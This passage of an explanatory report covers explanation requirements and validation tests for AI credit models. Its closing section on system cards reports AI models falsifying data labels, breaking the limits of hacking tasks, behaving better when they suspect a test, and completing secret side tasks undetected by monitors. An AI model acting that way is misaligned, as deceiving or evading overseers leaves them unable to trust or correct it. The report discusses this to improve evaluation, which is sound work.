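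An explain-then-predict model can predict from its explanation and still fail to meet this standard. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the selector sent the predictor only "Two missed payments" because of the card balances. A notice citing missed payments would name a factor that the predictor scored, but it would probably break the rule against omitting a principal reason, because it would leave out the card balances that decided the outcome.

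The commentary also covers lenders that combine a score with human judgement. If the score alone leads to a refusal, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passes the scoring stage but a loan officer refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If the score falls in a middle band and the officer makes the final decision to refuse, the reasons must come from both. A faithful explanation of the model is not enough in that case, because the lender must also know what the officer relied on.

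### Choosing the principal reasons

Lenders can choose the principal reasons in several ways, two of which the commentary describes. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for a group, either applicants who just reached the pass mark or all applicants. In the invented points table below, more points mean a safer borrower.

| Factor | Our applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
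|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 20 | 45 | 50 |
| Card balances | 10 | 30 | 45 |
| Time in job | 30 | 20 | 22 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, our applicant is 25 points short on payment record and 20 short on card balances, so payment record is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 30 and 35, so card balances are the main reason. As with the additive credit model, the main reason depends on the comparison, and the regulation allows either answer.

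A lender that uses only three factors could avoid the problem by listing both shortfalls. The choice of average matters more in a model with dozens of factors. The commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, so the choice may determine whether a factor appears in the notice at all.

Both methods also require a separate score for each factor. Points tables and additive models provide these scores, but a neural network does not, so its owner would need a post-hoc method such as SHAP to produce similar scores. The commentary allows any method whose results are "substantially similar" to the two it describes, but does not define how similar they must be.

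### The withdrawn circulars

In its 2022 circular, a type of guidance for the agencies that enforce consumer law, the CFPB rejected the excuse that a model is too complicated to explain. It added in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. This is much like Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes.

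In a second circular, from September 2023, the CFPB addressed whether lenders with complex models could rely on the checklist of reasons on its sample forms. Its answer was "in many circumstances, no", according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023).

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, through a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It gave three reasons, none of which concerned the accuracy of explanations. It wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back its enforcement, and it did not think anyone's reliance on the guidance justified keeping it. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

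The regulation and its commentary remain in force and already contained much of what was in the circulars. For example, a lender still can't tick the closest reason on a sample form if its model did not use that factor. The withdrawal removed the explicit warning about post-hoc explanations, but a lender that uses them must still give accurate reasons. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026), published nearly a year after the withdrawal, treats specific and accurate reasons as a legal requirement. It also discusses checking that an explanation technique is reliable in the lender's setting.

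The larger change may be in enforcement. The CFPB planned to limit its enforcement to what the law strictly requires, noting that other federal agencies and the states have overlapping powers.

### Guidance on model risk

Bank supervisors, by contrast, want to know whether a bank can trust its own models. From 2011, the main American guidance was SR 11-7, a letter the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. Under SR 11-7, supervisors expected banks to keep a list of their models, document them, and have people who had not built them look for weaknesses. Validation consisted of judging whether a model's design was sound, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its predictions with real outcomes. They also expected banks to review each model at least once a year.

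On April 17, 2026, the agencies replaced that letter with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps the three parts of validation but makes them less obligatory. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of the law. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it lets each bank decide when to carry out reviews.

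SR 26-2 also narrowed the definition of model risk from adverse consequences in general, as in SR 11-7, to adverse financial consequences. A bank that wrongly refuses our applicant loses only the profit on one loan, so the harm to the applicant may hardly count under the new definition.

Under SR 26-2, a bank may use explanations when it assesses whether a model's design is sound. For some models, the agencies accept that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind the design. A bank could therefore use SHAP values to check that its credit model relies on sensible factors, or skip explanations and compare the model's predictions with another model's. SR 26-2 does not require the measures to be faithful, and it gives applicants no right to reasons. It treats explanations as evidence about a model in general, and Fleisher's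 defence of approximate explanations is strongest for that use.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which writes text or produces other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself. It therefore doesn't cover a language model that writes a reasoning trace before it estimates a risk. It presumably does cover an extractive model that selects words and returns a probability. The program that turned a lender's policy into three lines of code might fall outside the guidance, both because a language model wrote it and because the guidance excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

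Banks must still decide for themselves how to control the systems the guidance leaves out. The OCC announced in its bulletin on the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The bulletin also cancelled the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

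On November 4, 2026, the OCC published a framework for bank examiners who encounter AI systems. Following an October executive order, it uses "Super Intelligence" for what the federal government previously called artificial intelligence, and the term does not imply abilities beyond those of humans. The OCC includes credit decisions among the uses that examiners may review, and it considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems than to other models.

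The framework creates no new requirements, and Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) points out that banks do not even have to assess themselves against it. The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple or advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent allowed to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

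Examiners can sort uses into four illustrative tiers. Tier 1, the highest, is for systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances, and Tier 4 is for tools that people fully control and that expose no customer or financial data, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that real-time credit decisions are in Tier 1 and AI-assisted underwriting is in Tier 2. A language model that automatically refused our applicant would therefore be in Tier 1, and one that wrote an assessment for a loan officer would be in Tier 2. The OCC gives no formula for assigning tiers and no fixed set of controls for each, as Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes.

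Explainability is one factor in choosing a tier. Legal 500 describes it as whether an examiner can trace an output to a rationale good enough for legal duties such as adverse action notices. A model that explains before it predicts gives a written rationale for every refusal, but the tests with biased prompts and hints showed that such text can leave out what changed the answer. The notice has to describe the factors that counted, so a rationale is good enough for it only if it is faithful. The answer to the OCC's question therefore depends on faithfulness, although it affects only how closely an examiner might look at a system.

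The OCC also warns that human reviewers need the expertise, information, authority and time to reject what a system proposes, and that clicking a button to approve it is not enough, according to a summary in the National Law Review. The experiments on overreliance suggest that even a qualified reviewer with plenty of time may accept a wrong score if the explanation is convincing.

### European rights to an explanation

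The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. On February 27, 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22), the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right for credit scores. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check had rated the customer's finances as inadequate.

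The court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so handing over an algorithm or a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. If the credit company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests.

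This ruling requires explanations to be both faithful and usable. For our applicant, a suitable explanation might be that the estimate would have been 0.43 instead of 0.80 if the card balances had been below 90% of their limits. Judges in Yacoby and colleagues' study ignored statements like this, but an applicant has more use for them because the applicant can pay off a card.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. They have this right when a decision based on such a system significantly affects them in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Credit scoring of individuals is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The decision does not have to be fully automated, so the right can also apply when a loan officer makes the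 final choice. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

Article 86 is mainly about usable explanations. It has no phrase like Regulation B's "accurately describe", but an explanation that misstated the system's role could hardly be meaningful. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set Article 86 to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal did not change the date for Article 86, but the right to an explanation depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in the rules the Commission wanted to delay.

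### When accurate reasons don't lead to approval

An applicant can receive a true reason for a refusal, fix that problem and still be refused again. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) measured how often explanations written by language models have this fault. In one example, a family applying for American public housing has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact disqualifies the family, but the model's explanation mentions only the assets. If the family reduces its assets and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home.

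Whether an explanation has this fault depends on how the rules combine. Let R₁, R₂ and so on be the smallest sets of facts that are each enough to force a refusal, whatever the applicant's other facts are. Let Δ be the facts that the explanation cites and the applicant could change. Changing them can lead to approval only if

Δ ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i

The explanation must include at least one fact from every set. Suppose a lender refuses people who have both missed a payment and used over 90% of their card limits. There is one set, {missed payments, card balances}, and citing either fact is enough. If the lender instead refuses people for either problem alone, there are two sets, {missed payments} and {card balances}, and the explanation must cite both facts.

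Arunkumar V built simplified versions of seven real rule systems. Four controlled access to software, and the others covered food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of the seven, when there were two or more independent reasons for a denial, citing only one of them almost never gave the applicant a way to get approved. The exception was one of the software access systems, in which the reasons shared a fact.

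Twenty language models then explained refusals under these rules. When a refusal had several reasons, the five most capable models cited enough facts 92% to 99% of the time, compared with 23% to 70% for the eleven smallest. With four or more independent reasons, the most capable models' average fell to 84%. Telling a model to name every rule that caused the refusal raised the success rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 models that had been below 90%.

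Checking whether the cited reasons were correct did not separate explanations that offered a way to approval from those that did not. The AUC was 0.49, about the same as guessing. GPT-6 Luna reached an AUC of 0.62 when asked to judge whether the reasons were true, and 0.97 when asked whether acting on them would work. A bank that wants usable reasons should therefore test directly whether acting on them would work.

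The test behind these success rates was also lenient, because an explanation passed if any change to the facts it cited would lead to approval, even a change it did not suggest. When 13 models addressed the applicant directly, following their specific advice exactly led to approval only 8% to 56% of the time.

The results don't transfer directly to lending. None of the seven systems assessed credit, and no real applicants acted on the advice. The explanations were also post-hoc, because the rules made each decision. Arunkumar V also cites user studies in which ordinary lists of reasons helped people as much as descriptions of what to change, although each refusal in those studies had only one reason.

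Still, a credit score can cause the same difficulty. Suppose a lender using the earlier three-question model refuses anyone with an estimate above 0.50. Missed payments and card balances both raised our applicant's estimate, so a notice could accurately cite both. If the applicant goes a year without missing a payment but leaves the balances alone, the estimate falls only to 0.55, and the lender refuses again. Paying off enough of the cards would lower the estimate to 0.43, and the lender would approve the application. Regulation B does not require the lender to tell the applicant which of the two changes would work.

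The commentary's advice about four reasons can also conflict with the need to list every reason. Arunkumar V notes that a notice can follow that advice and still fail when more than four reasons apply. An applicant with five independent grounds for refusal could receive four accurate reasons, fix all four and be refused again because of the fifth.

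## How can a validator test the explanations before a model is used?

A bank can catch many of these faults before any applicant receives a notice. A validator, who checks a model independently of the people who built it, can run it on thousands of past files and edit those files freely. The validator can use the explanations to decide what to investigate. If they often cite age or postcode, the model may rely on a factor the law forbids.

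Explanations can also help a validator predict failures on new cases, which is roughly what the normalized simulatability gain measures. Suppose the explanations often cite the interest rate on a loan the applicant already has with the same bank. The model may then misjudge applicants as soon as the bank changes its rates, and the validator can foresee this before the bank loses money. If the bank plans to copy the explanations into adverse action notices, the validator also has to check that they are accurate enough for that.

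But a model's estimates can be wrong even if its explanations are perfectly faithful. To check the estimates, a validator has to compare them with real outcomes, a step that SR 26-2 keeps as part of validation.

### Two audits of credit explanations

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit model and then audited the explanations that a language model wrote for it. The credit model combined five machine-learning models trained on 26,064 loan applications and reached an AUC of 0.954 on another 6,517. SHAP and LIME scored how much each feature raised or lowered a risk estimate. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, then wrote a few sentences from the four features with the largest scores, each marked as increasing or decreasing the risk.

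The audit consists of three checks that a computer can run on every explanation:

- Membership: each factor in the explanation was among the four supplied.
- Direction: the explanation and the score agree on whether the factor raised or lowered the risk.
- Coverage: the explanation includes the factor with the largest score.

Pratama and Tseng applied the checks to one loan applicant, a 34-year-old tenant who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a venture. The model estimated a 0.94 probability of default. Phi-2 wrote that age, income, home ownership and the purpose of the loan all increased the risk. Three of those claims had the wrong direction, because the scores for age (−0.009), income (−0.057) and purpose (−0.072) were negative. Age was also not among the four features supplied. Phi-2 left out the size of the loan, which had a score of +0.330, nearly three times the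 next largest.

Pratama and Tseng suspect that Phi-2's general beliefs about credit, such as that a high income is good, overrode the scores. That doesn't explain the mistake about income, since both the belief and the score would have led Phi-2 to write that income lowered the risk. Perhaps Phi-2 presented everything it mentioned as a reason for the high estimate. A single case can't show how often such mistakes happen, and Phi-2 is a very small model from 2023. But the prompt correctly stated which factors raised or lowered the risk, so the case does show that a careful prompt doesn't guarantee a correct explanation.

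All three checks would miss a different fault. An applicant's history of default ranked 16th of 17 features in importance, although it was a leading predictor in a simpler linear model. Pratama and Tseng attribute this to the lender's letter grade for each loan, which already reflects past defaults. A notice based on the scores would cite the grade and never the default, so it would be accurate about the model but of little use to the applicant. The estimates were also poorly calibrated. On 500 test cases, they differed from actual default rates by about 12 percentage points on average, and no check of the explanations could have found that.

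Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested three larger language models on 500 LendingClub loans. They had trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model to predict default from 24 features, and ranked the features by their contribution to each prediction. When the language models had to copy the correct ranking, they made one mistake in 3,000 responses, writing "2 Months" instead of "2 Years" in the name of a feature.

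They did much worse when they received only the borrower's details and the estimated risk, and had to work out the four most important features themselves. The table shows the average share of their four chosen features that was correct, with and without two worked examples in the prompt.

| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
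|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |

Picking four of the 24 features at random would get 16.7% right on average, so without examples the language models ranged from well below chance to slightly above it. The correct answers for XGBoost came from SHAP, which is an approximation. The contributions in a logistic regression are exact, so the low scores on that model are better evidence that general knowledge of credit is a poor guide to a particular model.

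The near-perfect copying is consistent with the Phi-2 case. Geng and colleagues asked only for a list of names, without sentences or directions, so the most serious of Phi-2's mistakes could not have occurred. They also didn't test whether the language models would copy a false ranking.

The explanations in both studies were post-hoc, so the error rates are weak evidence about explain-then-predict models. The three checks are still useful if a bank has a language model write its letters from an explain-then-predict model's rationale. In the earlier model with three yes-or-no questions, long employment has a weight of −0.6, so a letter that gave nine years with one employer as a reason for refusal would fail the direction check. The checks don't work on a reasoning trace, because it has no list of exact contributions to compare it with. A validator has to test a trace by making changes and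 rerunning the model.

### When is a whole model explained?

Checking individual explanations doesn't show whether anyone understands the model as a whole. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, propose a criterion for whether a model is inherently explainable. A developer divides the model into parts, states what each part does, and supports each claim with evidence the intended audience accepts, such as a derivation or an experiment that removes the part. The developer then does the same for each point where parts combine, up to the complete model. If this covers every part and every combination, the model meets the criterion. A model that doesn't meet it may still be explainable in some other way.

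The requirement about combinations rules out some models that look simple. Each coefficient in a regression with 10,000 features has a clear meaning, but knowing that the contributions add up gives a reader almost no insight. Neural networks usually fail at an earlier step, which is finding parts that a person could describe. Even a small network with two layers of 16 units can have 336 connections, which form about 10¹⁰¹ subsets, and its layout gives no indication of which subsets do something describable.

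Merry and colleagues' main example is PREDICT, which about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use to estimate a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over five years. Its developers derived it from the records of 401,752 patients. It uses 12 factors and three interactions between them:

risk = 1 − S^exp(η)

Here η is the sum of the contributions, and S is the chance that a patient with average measurements and no extra risk factors stays free of the disease for five years. For women, S is 0.9832, so a woman with η = 0 has a risk of 1.7%. Smoking multiplies her rate of disease by 1.86, which raises the risk to 1 − 0.9832^1.86 = 3.1%.

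The full explanation has 12 statements about single factors, four about groups of factors and one about the whole model. Putting each claim next to its evidence makes mistakes easy to find, such as the published claim that former smokers have a 15% to 25% higher risk than people who never smoked. The figures given as evidence are 1.09 for women and 1.08 for men, an increase of only 8% to 9%. Merry and colleagues drafted the explanation with generative AI and checked it by hand, but missed this error.

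A correct statement about PREDICT can also mislead a patient. PREDICT multiplies a woman's estimated rate by 1.40 if she takes blood-pressure medication, because doctors prescribe it to people who are already at higher risk. A patient told that the medication raised her estimate might stop taking it. Merry and colleagues stress that their criterion concerns only the model, which can be "inherently explainable but wrong". The evidence that PREDICT's estimates are about right comes from patients' outcomes, which gave a calibration slope of 0.98 (1 is ideal).

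Few explain-then-predict models would meet the criterion. A lender could explain every weight in the three-question model, but would also have to explain how the language model answers the questions. For an extractive model, the lender would have to explain the selector.

### A sequence of tests

A validator can test an explain-then-predict model without understanding every part of it. The table shows how six tests would apply to the loan file if the model's rationale were "Two missed payments last year".

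| Test | What the validator does | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the rationale and vary the rest | Lower the card balances, keep the old rationale, and rerun only the prediction step | A predictor that uses more than the rationale |
| Change a stated factor | Remove the missed payments from the file and rerun the whole model | A stated reason that has little effect |
| Change an unstated factor | Lower the card balances and rerun the whole model | A selector or language model that relied on something it left out |
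| Look for leakage | Try to guess the prediction from the positions of the selected words, or from the phrasing alone | Codes and giveaway phrases |
| Repeat the run | Run the unchanged file many times | Random variation that looks like the effect of an edit |
| Test on later data | Compare estimates with outcomes for newer loans, and repeat the edits on them | Patterns that held only in the training years |

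A strict model should pass the fixed-rationale test automatically, so if its estimate changes, the software probably has a fault. The test is more informative for a language model with access to the file, because a changed estimate suggests that the model used the card balances directly.

To find out whether a strict model's selector used the balances, the validator has to change them and rerun the selector. These edits also keep the file realistic, unlike the deletions used to compute ERASER's comprehensiveness score.

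Validators should repeat runs and make trivial edits early in testing, to learn how much the output varies when nothing important in the input has changed. In Pratama and Tseng's system, changing the inputs by about 1% moved the estimate by 7.8 percentage points on average. If a validator lowered the card balances in a model that sensitive and the estimate fell by eight points, the result would show very little, because a trivial edit could have moved the estimate about as much.

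The test on later data takes the longest, because a loan may take years to default. A validator can shorten the wait by training a copy of the model on older loans and testing it on newer ones whose outcomes are known. Neither credit audit did this. Geng and colleagues split their loans from 2007 to 2011 at random instead of by date, and Pratama and Tseng's data had no dates.

### An example with 200 refusals

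Suppose a validator collects 200 refused files for which the model named card balances as the main reason. None of the explanations mentions the applicant's postcode. The validator lowers the card balances in every file to 10% of their limits and reruns the whole model, which now approves 130 of the applicants. That is 65%, with a 95% interval of

0.65 ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) = 0.65 ± 0.066

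or about 58% to 72%. The validator then restores the balances and changes only the postcodes. This reverses 30 decisions, or 15%, with an interval of about 10% to 20%.

The validator may conclude that card balances affect many of these decisions, and that lowering them has a much larger effect than these changes of postcode. Because both tests use the same files, the exact interval for the 50-point difference depends on how many files had their decision change in both. At its widest, the interval runs from about 40 to 60 points.

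However good the first result looks, the bank should find the cause of the postcode result before it uses the model, because postcodes can stand in for race. If 8 of the 200 unedited files also switch to approval on a second run, random variation could account for about 8 of the 30 reversals. The other 22 or so would suggest that the model uses the postcode but leaves it out of its explanations.

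The explanations may have been faithful even for the 70 applicants whom the model still refused. Some estimates may have fallen a lot but stayed above the bank's limit, and for some applicants, missed payments alone may have justified the refusal. The validator should record the estimates as well as the decisions, and look most closely at files where the estimate barely changed.

The 130 explanations aren't proven faithful either. The balances mattered in those files, but another factor may have mattered more, which would make it false to call the balance the "main reason". The test also can't show that the model used its explanation, because the edit changed the file, and both the explanation and the prediction may depend on the file directly. Rerunning the prediction on the edited file with the old explanation would help separate the file's effect from the explanation's.

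The intervals account only for the random choice of these 200 files. They don't cover applicants the model refused for other reasons, or next year's applicants. Even if changing the postcodes had reversed none of the 200 decisions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which is 1,500 people among 100,000 refusals.

The test contains no information about who would have repaid, so the bank still has to check the model's calibration on the people it lent to.

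### Reasoning traces in system cards

AI developers face a similar problem when they assess their own models. They publish the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Developers also use reasoning traces as evidence, but the risks they assess are different, mostly that a model acting as an agent will break rules or deceive people.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, redid part of 54,218 past coding tasks in a simulation. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. The test compares behaviour, much like comparing default estimates with outcomes, though it relies on the monitor's judgement. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, so the researchers used the traces to check whether the comparison was fair. Astra's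 traces showed this suspicion in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. When the researchers excluded every task where either model's traces showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol.

That check misses any suspicion that the models did not write down. OpenAI also had a monitor judge whether Astra's reasoning about oversight had led to its behaviour in other tests, but calls that judgement "necessarily not causal" because it depends on interpreting the trace. Similarly, a validator who reads a trace about missed payments cannot establish from the text alone that they caused the prediction, so the sequence above relies on edits and reruns.

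Outside evaluators learned from Astra's traces, mostly about what they could not rely on. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one test. But at a high reasoning setting, 41.1% of samples contained a stated suspicion of being tested, so Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute examined some of the simulated hacking exercises in which Astra was most likely to overstep. Every trace included reasoning about the limits of the task, but Astra often broke them. Similarly, if a trace from a lender's model includes the rule that postcodes must not count, that is no evidence that the model ignored the postcode.

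Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses traces as one part of a longer argument about alignment risk, the risk that the model pursues harmful aims. The argument rests on numbered claims with evidence for each, a little like Merry and colleagues' paired statements. One claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what its reasoning contains and at completing secret side tasks undetected, which Anthropic took as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low. It had raised the rating from "very low" in August 2026 because of incidents in cybersecurity tests, not because of anything in this model's traces.

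OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 and o3 now also include results on how much the models' traces reveal. OpenAI has published data and code so that other developers can report the same measures. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, describes the tests, which could help a lender choose between models. They don't cover loan files, so the lender would still have to run its own tests.

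A lender needs the traces themselves to hold them fixed or search them for leakage, and it may not get them. Anthropic let the evaluator METR see Mythos 5.1's reasoning for ten working days. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's traces, so it had to compare Astra's rate of suspicion with that of the older GPT-5.5. A lender that receives only a model's final answer can still edit files and repeat runs.
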